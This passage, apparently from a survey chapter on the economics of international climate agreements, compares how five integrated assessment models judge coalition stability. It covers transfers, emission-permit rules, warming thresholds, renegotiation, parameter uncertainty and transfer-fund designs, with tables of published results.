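| Output lost to warming in 2100, no cooperation | 5.8% | 7.8% | 3.2% | 9.3% | 1.6% |
| Output lost to warming in 2100, full cooperation | 3.8% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
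| Emissions avoided by full cooperation, 2015–2100 | 37% | 46% | 38% | 43% | 12% |
| Europe's stake, compared with the largest in the model | 34% | 100% | 23% | 33% | 5% |

The rate of time preference measures only impatience. The interest rate, which the models use to compare money at different dates, also reflects economic growth, since people who expect to be richer later value a future dollar less. At the average interest rate in WITCH, a dollar of damage a century from now is worth about half a cent today, compared with 23 cents in CWS.

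The last row shows how much the models differ on which regions suffer from warming. Lessmann and colleagues measured each region's stake by how far the grand coalition's carbon price falls when that region leaves, because the coalition counts a region's damages only while that region is a member. Europe's stake is the largest in STACO and one of the smallest in RICE. Some of the damage estimates are also old. MICA's come from a 1995 book, and RICE's come from the original 1996 model, with updates from 2008.

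These differences affect who would leave. Without transfers, a coalition of the mainly rich OECD countries is internally unstable in all five models. Europe would stay in all of them, but the United States would stay only in MICA and CWS. In MICA, the United States accounts for 39% of the damages that set the coalition's carbon price and makes 21% of the emission cuts. In CWS, the two shares are almost equal, at 53% and 55%. In the other three models, where it would leave, its share of the cuts is 9 to 27 percentage points higher than its share of the damages.

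### The largest and the best coalitions

The table shows the main results. The middle columns cover coalitions that are internally and externally stable without transfers, and the columns on the right cover coalitions that transfers could hold together.

| Model | Largest stable coalition, no transfers | Welfare gap closed | Potentially internally stable coalitions | Largest of these | Most welfare gap closed | Most abatement gap closed |
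|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICA | 3 of 11 | 9% | 481 of 2,047 | 6 of 11 | 47% | 31% |
| STACO-3 | 2 of 12 | 3% | 2,130 of 4,095 | 9 of 12 | 68% | 59% |
| CWS 2.0 | 2 of 6 | 77% | 55 of 63 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% |
| WITCH | 2 of 13 | 5% | 5 of 7 tested | 4 of 13 | 38% | 17% |
| RICE | None | – | 7 of 63 | 2 of 6 | 11% | 12% |

Without transfers, stable coalitions are small in every model, and they achieve little except in CWS, where one of the two members is the whole "rest of the world". Transfers can make far more coalitions stable, and the best of these achieve much more.

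The largest stable coalition is not necessarily the best one. In STACO-3, transfers can stabilize coalitions of up to nine regions, but the coalition that Dellink and colleagues describe as closing 68% of the welfare gap has seven. A nine-member coalition that leaves out regions with large stakes or cheap abatement can achieve less than a smaller one that includes them.

Outsiders might still want to join these coalitions. Lessmann and colleagues confirm that the best coalition in STACO is also externally stable, because the model is superadditive. They do not report this for the other models.

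The WITCH results need particular caution. Solving the model takes so long that the economists tested only seven of its 8,178 possible coalitions of two or more regions. One of the untested coalitions may close more than 38% of the gap.

Lessmann and colleagues conclude that coalitions with suitable transfers achieve "about half or more" of what full cooperation would, in both welfare and abatement. This is too generous, because only STACO and CWS are clearly above half on both measures. MICA comes close to half on welfare but not on abatement, WITCH falls short on both, and RICE falls far short. It is safer to conclude that transfers help in all five models, but by widely varying amounts.

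The exact counts matter less than the largest sizes and the shares of the gap in the last two columns, which are the same in a 2014 draft by Lessmann and colleagues. That draft lists 61 potentially internally stable coalitions in CWS instead of 55, and 2,142 in STACO instead of 2,130.

### When a dollar is not worth the same to everyone

RICE and CWS both have six regions and belong to the same family of models, yet they give the lowest and highest results. The low damages in RICE are probably not enough to explain the difference. In the simple linear model, multiplying every country's stake by the same number changes the size of the coalition surplus but not its sign. In STACO-1, too, doubling the value of abatement hardly changed which coalitions were stable.

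The models' results may differ partly because they measure welfare differently. In RICE, only 7 of the 15 possible pairs can hold together, even with transfers. All 15 could if members were able to transfer payoffs without loss and the game were superadditive.

*Transferable and non transferable utility implementations of coalitional stability* (Kornek, Lessmann and Tulkens, 2014) explains the two approaches to payoffs. In CWS and STACO, payoffs are in money and a dollar is worth the same to every region, which economists call transferable utility. In MICA, WITCH and RICE, welfare depends on the logarithm of consumption per head, so an extra dollar adds more welfare in a poor region than in a rich one. Regions can transfer consumption but not welfare, so the coalition surplus σ(S), which adds up payoffs as if members could exchange them one for one, does not work as a test in these three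 models.

Kornek and colleagues replace it with a search for payments in consumption:

1. Solve the model for the coalition and record what each member consumes in every period.
2. Solve it again for each member's departure to find that member's outside payoff.
3. Pick any member and find the payments that make it as well off as possible while giving all the others at least their outside payoffs. Payments must balance in every period, and every member must have some consumption left.
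4. If the chosen member also gets at least its outside payoff, the coalition is potentially internally stable.

With a single period, this would be the same as counting money, because more consumption always means more welfare. With more periods, the timing of consumption also matters. In an invented example with two periods and no discounting, a region that consumes c₁ and then c₂ has welfare ln c₁ + ln c₂. Outside the coalition, it would consume 4 in each period. Inside, it pays for abatement early and benefits late, so it consumes 2 and then 7. Its total consumption is higher inside, at 9 instead of 8, but its welfare is lower, at ln 14 instead of ln 16.

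Suppose a second member has the same outside option but consumes 7 and then 2 inside the coalition. If it pays the first region 2.5 in the first period and gets 2.5 back in the second, both consume 4.5 in each period and prefer to stay. Each member's payments add up to zero, but the coalition would fail without them.

Such payments would have to continue for as long as the model runs, which is 145 years in WITCH and 245 in RICE. Kornek and colleagues do not regard this as realistic. They calculate the payments only after the coalition has chosen its abatement and investment, to see whether stability is possible, and do not predict that any region would pay.

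In RICE and WITCH, the coalition maximises its members' combined welfare instead of their combined income. Since a dollar matters less to a rich region, the coalition has rich members make emissions cuts that cost more per tonne than those of poor members. The same total abatement would be cheaper if every member faced the same carbon price, and the extra cost leaves less to share. This could explain why so many pairs fail in RICE.

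The search for transfers was also narrower in RICE and WITCH, because the economists held discount rates fixed. According to the 2014 draft, this constrained the search heavily. The results for these two models may therefore understate how much transfers could enlarge stable coalitions.

### Large coalitions and ambitious ones in WITCH

Other studies with WITCH produced much larger coalitions. Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues (2013), in *Incentives and stability of international climate coalitions*, used a version with 12 regions. They weighted the members' welfare so that each faced the same cost for its last tonne of abatement, which avoids the extra expense described above. They also assumed high damages, which by the end of the century were about twice those in the basic version of the model.

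The comparison covered only coalitions that included all the high-income regions and were technically able to keep greenhouse gases at or below 550 parts per million (ppm) of CO₂ equivalent in 2100, which corresponds to about 2.4 °C of warming. Seven coalitions qualified, and all of them included China and India. The table shows the concentration each would choose and whether transfers could make the coalition stable.

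| Time preference | Regions left out | Concentration in 2100 | Can transfers hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 546 ppm | No |
| 0.1% | Sub-Saharan Africa | 603 ppm | No, but only just |
| 0.1% | Sub-Saharan Africa and one other region (four coalitions) | 598–612 ppm | Yes |
| 0.1% | Sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and non-EU Eastern Europe | 603 ppm | Yes |
| 3% | None | 672 ppm | Yes |

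At the low rate of time preference, the grand coalition gains 477 trillion dollars from cooperation, but its members' individual gains from free-riding add up to 680 trillion. At the high rate, cooperation is worth only 133 trillion, but the gains from free-riding fall to 35 trillion, which leaves a surplus of 98 trillion. Patient regions care more about damage late in the century, so a coalition of them makes deeper emission cuts. This raises the cost of membership and makes free-riding more attractive.

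A coalition's size is therefore a poor guide to what it achieves. When regions are impatient, all twelve can stay together, but concentrations reach 672 ppm, compared with about 600 ppm under a coalition of nine or ten patient regions.

Kornek and colleagues criticise the test behind these results because it compares discounted totals of consumption, which ignores the timing problem in the two-period example. Bosetti and colleagues defend their test on the grounds that a member can move consumption between periods by changing how much it invests. In the example, a region that could shift 2.5 units from the second period to the first would consume 4.5 in each and stay in the coalition. The defence works if members can do this at the interest rate in the model. Bosetti and colleagues also describe their test as stricter than necessary, so transfers might hold together some of the coalitions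 that fail it.

Results for WITCH vary widely between studies. Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues (2009), in *The Incentives to Participate in, and the Stability of, International Climate Coalitions*, concluded that transfers could stabilise neither the grand coalition nor any smaller coalition that mattered for the climate. In the 2013 study, transfers could hold all 12 regions together at a time preference of 3%. In the five-model comparison, which also started from 3%, the largest coalition that passed the stability test had 4 of 13 regions. The last two studies differ in their regions, welfare weights, stability tests and the coalitions they examined. No experiment changes these one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

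### Why conventional formulas break coalitions up

Lessmann and colleagues also tested conventional transfers, using tradable emission permits. They allocated permits by grandfathering, by population (the "egalitarian" rule), by inverse income ("ability to pay"), and in inverse proportion to base-year emissions ("historic responsibility"). Under the last rule, if one of two members emitted ten times as much as the other in the base year, the smaller emitter receives 10/11 of all the permits.

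The table shows how many coalitions are internally stable under each rule.

| Model | No transfers | Grandfathering | Egalitarian | Historic responsibility | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICA | 54 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| STACO-3 | 23 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| CWS 2.0 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| WITCH (seven tested) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RICE | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only grandfathering in CWS increases the number. Almost everywhere else, the permits break up coalitions that would have held without any transfers.

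The economists found that the rules often send money in the wrong direction and often transfer too much of it. They compared each rule's payments with those that would give every member exactly its outside payoff. In the next table, the percentage is the share of members for whom the rule's payment goes in the right direction. The second figure is the average size of the transfers in billions of dollars, discounted to the present. The table includes a fifth rule, which allocates permits by the emissions expected without climate policy.

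| Transfers | MICA | STACO-3 | CWS 2.0 | WITCH | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that match outside payoffs | 100%, 18 | 100%, 532 | 100%, 8,334 | 100%, 239 | 100%, 2 |
| Expected emissions | 64%, 24 | 54%, 195 | 48%, 3,562 | 46%, 96 | 79%, 1 |
| Grandfathering | 50%, 157 | 41%, 866 | 87%, 12,135 | 54%, 279 | 50%, 8 |
| Egalitarian | 48%, 219 | 56%, 1,537 | 40%, 18,382 | 23%, 383 | 21%, 44 |
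| Ability to pay | 67%, 386 | 75%, 2,770 | 66%, 25,592 | 8%, 542 | 50%, 103 |
| Historic responsibility | 71%, 513 | 57%, 3,968 | 85%, 58,451 | 54%, 1,511 | 64%, 144 |

Many of the percentages are close to 50%, about what chance would produce. The CWS results show why the size of transfers matters as well as their direction. In that model, grandfathering and historic responsibility send money in the right direction about equally often, for 87% and 85% of members. But grandfathering moves about one and a half times as much money as necessary and stabilises 16 coalitions, whereas historic responsibility moves seven times as much as necessary and stabilises none.

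In WITCH, the ability-to-pay rule moves money in the direction stability requires for only 8% of members. Since the rule favours poor regions, this suggests that the payments needed for stability mostly run from poorer members to richer ones in the coalitions tested. Sub-Saharan Africa and India have the largest stakes, so they have more reason than most to stay without being paid. Few governments would accept a treaty in which poor countries pay rich ones to cut emissions, even if it passed the stability test.

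Transfers can also be too small. In STACO, CWS and WITCH, transfers through permits based on expected emissions are less than half the necessary amount. Transfers also vary widely between coalitions. In STACO's best seven-member coalition, Europe and the United States pay the others 3.4 trillion dollars, more than six times the model's average.

Some transfer formulas did help in earlier STACO studies, mostly because they guaranteed members their no-agreement payoffs. This guarantee, which permits do not provide, is enough to make any pair of regions internally stable. Without transfers, 23 of the 66 possible pairs in STACO-3 are internally stable, and no larger coalition is. A formula with the guarantee would make all 66 pairs internally stable.

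The studies also reported different things. The earlier ones mostly gave the best stable coalition under each formula, whereas Lessmann and colleagues counted all the internally stable ones. A formula could make most coalitions unstable and still leave a stable one that achieves more than any stable coalition did before.

### Who pays whom

To see which regions pay when transfers match outside payoffs, Lessmann and colleagues calculated how often each region receives money across all the potentially internally stable coalitions. They correlated this frequency with the region's stake and with its abatement potential, which is how much it would cut emissions at a given carbon price. A correlation of −1 would mean that regions with a higher stake or potential receive money less often, without exception.

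| Correlation with receiving money | MICA | STACO-3 | CWS 2.0 | WITCH | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | −0.80 | −0.96 | −0.91 | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| Abatement potential | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.86 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

In MICA, STACO and CWS, regions with large stakes are clearly more likely to pay. They benefit most from the coalition's abatement, so they have a surplus above their outside payoffs. In WITCH and RICE, the correlation is weak and not statistically significant, though few coalitions in these models pass the test.

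The correlations do not support the further conclusion by Lessmann and colleagues that these regions compensate the ones that can abate cheaply. The only significant correlation for abatement potential is in CWS, where regions with more potential are *less* likely to receive money. This is probably because the rest-of-the-world region ranks first in CWS for both stake and abatement potential, and its stake makes it a payer.

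The pattern does appear in some individual coalitions. In STACO-3's best coalition, China has the most abatement potential and receives the largest payment. The United States also has high potential, but it pays rather than receives. Cheap abatement seems to make a region a recipient only if its own stake is small.

### A sudden loss at a temperature threshold

In all five models, damages rise smoothly with temperature. If warming past a certain point caused a sudden loss, one country's departure could matter much more. *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* (2025) is one of the few studies of such tipping points to examine partial coalitions. It notes that most research on them considers only full cooperation or none.

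Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues (2020) added a warming threshold to the MICA and WITCH models in *Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions*. In their main case, every region loses an extra 4% of its output each year once warming passes the threshold. They assumed the 4% figure, as there is little evidence on how large such a loss would be.

The effect depends on whether a region is pivotal, meaning that the others would give up on staying below the threshold if it left. Emmerling and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the grand coalition needs a carbon price of p to stay below the threshold, and cₖ is the slope of region k's abatement costs. The region then abates p/cₖ, at a cost of p²/2cₖ. If it is pivotal and would lose δₖ when the threshold is crossed, it stays if

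p²/2cₖ < δₖ.

A region that is not pivotal has no such reason to stay. If it leaves, the others cut their emissions further to make up for it, so it avoids both the cost of abatement and the damage.

With a threshold at 2.5 °C, eight of the eleven regions in MICA are pivotal. Six of them, including the United States, Europe and India, would stay in the grand coalition without being paid. The other two, China and the Middle East, would leave because their abatement would cost them more than the damage. Russia, Japan and the rest of the world are not pivotal and would also leave. The six gain enough to pay the other five, so transfers can hold all eleven together. Without a threshold, transfers in MICA could hold together at most six regions.

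Transfers could hold MICA's grand coalition together in only nine of the 45 combinations of threshold temperature and damage that Emmerling and colleagues tried. If the threshold is too low, warming exceeds it even under full cooperation, and if it is too high, the remaining regions can stay below it after one leaves, so few regions are pivotal. The effects are weaker in WITCH, partly because its energy systems change slowly and the remaining regions cannot adjust their emissions as sharply after a departure.

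Uncertainty weakens the effect further. If regions must decide whether to join when there is only a 50% chance that the threshold exists, Africa and Latin America no longer want to stay in MICA's grand coalition without payment, though the other four regions still do.

Emmerling and colleagues also considered the case where one region's departure makes the whole coalition collapse. In MICA, nearly every region does better in the grand coalition than with no agreement, so the threat of collapse could hold the coalition together. In WITCH, only 4 of the 13 regions do better, and the other nine would prefer collapse unless they received transfers.

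## Payments over time: renegotiation and uncertain payoffs in STACO

The results so far come from tests in which countries decide once whether to join and know exactly what their payoff would be in each coalition. In practice, governments can renegotiate a treaty after some decades, and estimates of climate damage are highly uncertain. Economists have used STACO, the twelve-region model, to relax both assumptions.

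### How a later agreement changes the value of leaving

Weikard and Dellink divide the century into two commitment periods. At the start of each period, countries decide whether to join the coalition, and they keep to that decision until the period ends.

The second agreement is the last one, so it has to pass the standard stability test. Countries have an additional reason to stay in the first agreement, because the other members can respond to a departure when the second period begins. Those members stay together until then, so a country that leaves still gets its outside payoff for the first period. Several coalitions are usually stable at the start of the second period, and some are much worse for the leaver than others. Weikard and Dellink assume that the countries then form the one that is worst for the leaver.

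Let S₁ be the first coalition. Let vᵢ be what member i gets in the second period if nobody has left, and pᵢ what it gets if it has left and the others punish it. Weikard and Dellink's condition for the first agreement to hold can then be rearranged as

σ(S₁) + Σ(vᵢ − pᵢ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the members of S₁. The coalition surplus σ(S₁) can therefore be negative, as long as the members together have at least that much to lose in the second period.

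The usual optimal transfer rule misses such coalitions, because it gives every member its full outside payoff in the first period. A member with something to lose later will stay for less, namely

uᵢ(S₁ − i) − (vᵢ − pᵢ).

Renegotiation also makes it important who gets the surplus of the second coalition. When countries decide only once, members can divide the surplus in any way without affecting stability. With renegotiation, a share of the second surplus can reward a country for having joined the first agreement. A country that joins only in the second period needs just its outside payoff to join, and giving it more doesn't help stabilise the first agreement. Weikard and Dellink therefore give the entire surplus to countries that belong to both coalitions.

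### A two-period example

Suppose the four players A, B, C and D from the earlier example play their game twice, without discounting. In a single game, the grand coalition earns 17⅔, which is 1 short of its members' combined outside payoffs of 18⅔. Now suppose the grand coalition forms in the first period and ABC forms in the second, with B receiving all of ABC's surplus.

If A leaves the grand coalition, the players form CD in the second period, and A gets only 1. If B leaves, the players still form ABC, but B gets no share of the surplus. If C or D leaves, the players form CD, and the other member of CD takes everything.

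| Player | Outside payoff, period 1 | Payoff in period 2 if punished | Total from leaving | Payoff in period 2 if nobody leaves | Needed in period 1 to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4⅓ | 1 | 5⅓ | 3⅓ | 2 |
| B | 7 | 2⅓ | 9⅓ | 4⅔ | 4⅔ |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4⅓ | 0 | 4⅓ | 4⅓ | 0 |
| Total | 18⅔ | 3⅓ | 22 | 13⅓ | 8⅔ |

The players now need only 8⅔ in the first period, so the grand coalition has 9 to spare.

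The reward would be enough here even without the threat of a worse coalition. If ABC formed in the second period whatever happened in the first, and B lost only its share of the surplus by leaving, the grand coalition would have 1⅓ to spare. If B also kept its share after leaving, nobody would lose anything later by leaving, and the shortfall of 1 would return.

Weikard and Dellink exclude threats that all players would want to abandon. For example, ABD is stable under their assumptions and would give B only 1. But if the players formed ABC instead and gave its surplus to C, then B, C and D would all be better off and A no worse off. The players would therefore not carry out a threat to form ABD.

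### A grand coalition for the first 10 or 20 years

Weikard and Dellink applied optimal transfers to STACO without renegotiation and found 108 stable coalitions for which no other stable coalition would make everyone better off. The best has five members: the United States, Eastern Europe, China, India and the dynamic Asian economies. It closes 46% of the welfare gap. The next table shows how a single renegotiation changes the best result, depending on its timing.

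| Renegotiation after | Members of first coalition | Gap closed over the century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12 | 52% |
| 20 years | 12 | 59% |
| 30 years | 11 (all but the European Union) | 62% |
| 40 years | 9 | 60% |
| 50 years | 8 | 57% |
| 60 years | 6 | 54% |
| 70 years | 6 | 52% |
| 80 years | 5 | 49% |
| 90 years | 5 | 47% |
| No renegotiation | 5 | 46% |

All twelve regions can cooperate in the first period if they renegotiate after 10 or 20 years. In every case, the second coalition consists of the same five regions that cooperate without renegotiation, because no later agreement remains to deter the others from free-riding.

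Early renegotiation leaves more of the century to punish a member that leaves, so it supports a larger first coalition, but that coalition also ends sooner. The best compromise is to renegotiate after 30 years. The transfers also matter. Weikard and Dellink report that an earlier two-period study with a fixed transfer formula closed only 25% of the gap.

### How harsh the punishment must be

The 30-year agreement depends heavily on the threat. If only the first period mattered, eight of the eleven members would gain by leaving. The published figures for all eleven sum to a coalition surplus of about −$960 billion for that period, so the members together must have at least that much to lose afterwards.

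Japan, for example, would gain $650 billion by leaving the first agreement. It expects $1,282 billion as an outsider in the second period, so the punishment has to take away at least half of that. The same is true of the other five regions that belong only to the first coalition.

Halving an outsider's payoff means giving up most of the cooperation. In the results without renegotiation, Japan gets $1,933 billion when the best five-member coalition forms and $943 billion when there is no agreement. To punish Japan enough, the other regions would probably have to give up nearly all cooperation for 70 years.

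Weikard and Dellink call their threats credible because the punishing coalition is stable, meaning no single region could gain by leaving or joining it. Chander and Tulkens require less of the threat to disband, but stability does not explain why countries would choose that coalition over a better one. In the four-player example, C and D have to form CD to punish A. Together they would get 1 under CD, compared with 5⅓ under ABC. The threat works only because B, who gets 6 as an outsider to CD, prefers CD to ABC.

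The result also requires countries to agree in advance on a different response to each possible departure, and to carry out those responses decades later. The grand coalition in the first period is therefore best read as what renegotiation could support if countries coordinated on harsh punishments, not as evidence that they would do so.

*Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions* (Okada, 2022) shows how countries can reach full cooperation without punishment if membership is irreversible. Members negotiate transfers over several rounds to attract outsiders. The grand coalition can form immediately if countries are patient enough and forms gradually if they are impatient, provided that a superadditivity condition holds. But irreversible membership is a commitment that the standard test assumes countries cannot make.

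### When costs and gains fall at different dates

The timing of payments matters when members can reconsider. Suppose a country loses 3 in each of two periods by being a member instead of an outsider, and the other members promise it 8 in total. If they pay all 8 at the start, the country is better off leaving after the first period. If they pay all 8 at the end, they will already have the abatement and may keep the money. Paying 4 in each period covers the country's loss at both dates. A test that only compares discounted totals treats all three schedules alike.

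This is a problem for the seven-member STACO-3 coalition if it depends on rich regions paying in advance for a century of abatement. China would have received its $1,245 billion at the start and could leave at the first renegotiation. In Weikard and Dellink's 30-year agreement, China instead receives $688 billion in the first period and $296 billion in the second.

*Financial Transfers*, a study of repeated climate cooperation, compares payments made before and after countries deliver emission cuts. If donors cannot commit in advance to pay, cooperation works in the most cases when they pay after the recipient has committed its investments but before the cuts materialise. Paying after the cuts are delivered requires smaller transfers where it works, but it works in fewer cases. If donors can commit in advance, paying after delivery works in the most cases and requires the smallest transfers.

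Nagashima and colleagues based their "dynamic" permits on a whole century's emissions to address a narrower timing problem, that some regions' emissions grow much faster than others'. The permits stabilised only two pairs, one with China and one with India, because they follow emissions and not what each region would gain outside the coalition. Membership was still a single decision, so the study did not test whether China or India would stay after its most profitable years.

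### How often is a coalition stable?

All these results use a single best estimate for each region's costs and benefits. *The stability likelihood of an international climate agreement* (Dellink, Finus and Olieman, 2008) replaces each estimate with a range of possible values. It uses a simple version of STACO with no transfers and constant abatement over the century.

Their method has four steps:

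1. Draw a value for the worldwide benefit of abating one tonne of carbon. The average is $77, with a 5% chance of a value below −$9 and a 5% chance of one above $245.
2. Draw each region's share of that benefit and its abatement costs. The shares are very uncertain: the standard deviation is about 60% of the average for the United States and 200% for India. For costs it is only 12.5% in OECD regions and 25% elsewhere.
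3. Calculate the payoffs for every possible coalition and test whether each one is stable.
4. Repeat this about 40,000 times. A coalition's stability likelihood is the share of draws in which it is stable.

The table shows the grand coalition and the three coalitions with the highest likelihood. The internal stability figures come from an earlier version of the study, Dellink, Finus and Olieman (2005), in *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*.

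| Coalition | Internally stable | Internally and externally stable | Same, excluding draws where abatement has no value | Average welfare gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, European Union | 33% | 24% | 15% | 3% |
| United States, Japan | 27% | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| United States, European Union | 33% | 14% | 5% | 7% |
| All twelve regions | 9% | 9% | 0% | 100% |

In about 9% of draws, abatement has no value or does harm. No region abates in these draws, so every region is indifferent between joining and staying out, and every coalition counts as stable. The grand coalition is stable only in these trivial cases.

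If every parameter has its average value, as in a standard analysis, Japan and the European Union form a stable coalition. Japan would lose $79 billion by leaving and the European Union $12 billion, and no outsider would gain by joining. But the coalition is unstable in 76% of the draws of the parameter values.

Testing stability only at average values can also hide a coalition's chance of being stable. Dellink and colleagues repeated the exercise with an average benefit of $37 per tonne. No coalition is then stable at average values, but the coalition of Japan and the European Union is still stable in 20% of draws, or 15% without the trivial ones. That 15% is the same as before, although the standard test's result changes from stable to unstable.

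A likelihood of 24% means that the coalition is stable in 24% of the draws. It is not the chance that the coalition will form, because several coalitions can be stable in the same draw and the method does not predict which of them countries would choose. The likelihood also covers only uncertainty about the model's parameters, not about whether the model itself is right.

The effect of uncertainty on cooperation depends on when countries learn the true values. With the higher benefit, average world welfare is $9,251 billion if regions decide using averages and $9,105 billion if they learn the values first. With the lower benefit, learning first raises welfare from $2,520 billion to $2,724 billion, because no coalition would otherwise form. Earlier theoretical studies, which assumed that countries looked identical beforehand, mostly found that learning does harm.

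### Which parameters matter most

Uncertainty about how benefits are divided among regions affects stability far more than uncertainty about costs. When Dellink and colleagues fixed each region's share of the benefits at its average, the likelihood that a coalition of Japan and the European Union is stable rose from 24% to 63%. Fixing abatement costs left it at 24%.

They also used a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to see which draws make this pair stable. A large European share of the benefits makes the pair more stable because it gives the European Union more reason to stay. Large shares for Brazil, India, the United States or the rest of the world make it less stable because those regions then want to join. Japan's share has no significant effect. Its abatement costs rise so steeply that it abates little and usually wants to stay whatever its share.

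In the probit, the worldwide benefit of abatement ranks first, with higher benefits making the pair less stable. This is probably largely because the trivial draws, which count as stable, all have a benefit of zero or less. Without these draws, the pair is stable in about 16% of cases, almost the same as the 17% when the benefit is fixed at $77. The regression also explains little of the variation, with a pseudo-R² of 0.09.

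Dekker and Dellink varied the shape of the damage distribution in a later stochastic version of STACO. They found that a greater chance of very high damages makes ambitious coalitions more likely to be stable, so stability depends on more than the average level of damage.

Other parameters affect both the gains from cooperation and the temptation to leave. In Nagashima's thesis, a higher discount rate increases the number of stable coalitions because it makes future benefits, and therefore free-riding on them, less valuable. More productive research into abatement raises payoffs but leaves fewer coalitions internally stable. Nagashima also tested several ways technology could spread between regions, including spillovers limited to coalition members. These lowered costs and increased abatement, but none was strong enough to overcome free-riding in large coalitions.

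### Transfers under uncertainty

Even with optimal transfers, a coalition can be stable by only a very small margin. In Weikard and Dellink's best coalition without renegotiation, the United States would lose only $9 billion by leaving, India $3 billion, China $2 billion, and Eastern Europe and the dynamic Asian economies $1 billion each. These losses add up to the coalition's total surplus of $16 billion, about 0.6% of the members' joint payoff.

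If countries learn the true payoffs before they join, they can recalculate the transfers, and the coalition may survive. If they set the transfers before learning the payoffs, even a small error could make one member better off outside the coalition. Renegotiation lets them correct such errors, but it also gives a dissatisfied member a chance to leave.

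## Who pays and who accepts: transfer funds, fairness and laboratory tests

Climate models can calculate which payments would hold a coalition together, but not whether any government would offer the money or whether the recipients would accept the terms. Economists have modelled international funds to study what countries would agree to pay, and have run laboratory experiments to see what people will accept.

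### Three kinds of fund

In the standard test, members choose the abatement that is best for them jointly. In Kornek and Edenhofer's *The strategic dimension of financing global public goods* (2020), members of a fund instead choose their own abatement selfishly, but those that abate more than average receive money from those that abate less. Countries first agree on how much each new member will add to the scale of these payments, then decide whether to join, and finally decide how much to abate.

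All countries in the model are identical, so all members abate the same amount and no money changes hands. Members abate because they would owe a payment if they did less than the others. They stay in the fund because the others would abate less if they left, and how much less depends on how the fund calculates payments.

Kornek and Edenhofer compare three designs, all starting from five members that abate 5 units each. The last column of the table is for a world of only five countries, where a member that stays gets 12.5.

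| The fund pays for | Abatement of each remaining member after one leaves | Payoff of the leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average total costs | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Above-average marginal costs | 4 | 16.5 |
| Shares of a fixed sum, in proportion to abatement | 4.86 | 19.9 |

In a fund of fixed size, every member pays in the same amount and gets back a share that depends on its abatement. If one of the five leaves, the fund shrinks by a fifth, but fewer members compete for the money. If the others abate less, each unit of abatement also earns a larger share of the fund. The remaining members therefore reduce their abatement very little, and the member that left keeps nearly all the benefits. Kornek and Edenhofer consider the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, similar to this design.

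A fund can instead base payments on marginal cost, the cost of the last tonne abated. Marginal cost is easy to observe because it equals the carbon tax or the price of an emission permit. When a member leaves this fund, each of the others abates one unit less, as in a standard coalition of five. A fund with such high payments would fail, so countries settle for lower payments. All countries then join, but each abates only three times as much as it would alone. With ten countries, this closes 40% of the welfare gap, compared with 12% for the standard coalition of three. With a hundred countries, it closes only 4%.

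The fund based on total costs does best. If all n countries belong to it, each member bears only 1/n of any extra cost, so it chooses the abatement that is best for everyone. If one country leaves, the remaining members each bear twice that share, 2/n, and halve their abatement. In Barrett's example with ten countries, the leaver would get 18,200, less than the 20,000 it gets by staying, whereas leaving a standard grand coalition would give it 32,600. All ten countries therefore join the fund, and it closes the whole gap.

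This result weakens if each additional unit of abatement is worth less than the one before. In two of Kornek and Edenhofer's simulations, 34 and 32 of the 40 countries join. If that value falls steeply, the fund achieves little, but there is also little to gain from cooperation. If costs rise more steeply than in the basic model, all countries still join, and the fund closes more than 90% of the gap in every case tested.

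A member that has abated little could still refuse to pay the others. Kornek and Edenhofer suggest that members pay the fund a deposit before they abate and get it back if they do their share. In Barrett's example, the deposit would have to be 17,820 per country, nearly five times what each country gets without an agreement.

The fund also depends on members keeping to its rules after a country leaves. In Barrett's example, the nine remaining countries would get 13,400 each under the original rules. They would get 16,600 if they raised the payments again to reach their best joint outcome, so they would have a reason to raise them. A country that expects them to do this will leave, because it would then get 32,600. Kornek and Edenhofer assume that countries can leave freely but cannot change the scale of payments, and they suggest that later work should study renegotiation.

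An independent body could at least stop donors from withholding payments. Kerr, Lippert and Lou (2019), in *Financial Transfers and Climate Cooperation*, consider a third party that collects the money in advance and releases it only after the recipient has cut its emissions.

### Paying countries that stay outside

Members can also pay outsiders to abate without asking them to join. Dutta and Mateen (2024), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, study such payments in the simple model with identical countries, where a stable coalition, or club, has at most three members. They consider a rule under which members pay outsiders only if the club reaches a certain size. If one member leaves a club of exactly that size, all payments stop.

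The largest stable club then has slightly more than half of all countries, or about 77 out of 150. Dutta and Mateen describe the result as a club of "at least" half, but about half is the most this rule can achieve when there are many countries. Their condition also allows smaller clubs, down to two members, if the threshold is lower.

In Barrett's example, the largest stable club has six of the ten countries. Each member abates six times as much as a country would alone, and the club pays each of the four outsiders to abate seven times as much. Members get 13,600 each and outsiders 23,000 each, compared with 3,800 each without an agreement. The club closes 84% of the welfare gap. Outsiders do better than members because members pay for the outsiders' extra abatement as well as their own.

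A member that left this club would get only 11,800, because the payments would stop. But stopping them would hurt the five remaining members, who would get 7,000 each instead of the 12,000 they would get if they kept paying. If the leaver expected them to keep paying, it would expect to get 19,800 by leaving, and the club of six would fail. Dutta and Mateen also examine a milder rule, under which members reduce the payments instead of ending them. In this example, the reduction would still have to be large enough that outsiders abate only about twice as much as they would alone.

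More than half of the countries can join if outsiders can also commit to making payments. Any country can then pay any other to abate, and one possible outcome is that all countries join and abate by the amount that is best for the world. Worse outcomes are also possible if countries make their promises simultaneously, because each would prefer the others to pay. Countries always reach the best level of abatement if they make their promises one after another. In both cases the promises must be binding, a difficulty that outside donors also face.

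Dutta and Mateen call the payments "reparations", after the argument that rich countries owe poor ones compensation for past emissions. In the model, however, the club pays outsiders only what it takes to change their behaviour, regardless of past harm. When abatement costs differ, the countries with the highest costs have the most reason to join the club and pay the others. Dutta and Mateen suggest that these would be developed countries, where labour is expensive. The money would then flow to poorer countries, but only because they can abate more cheaply.

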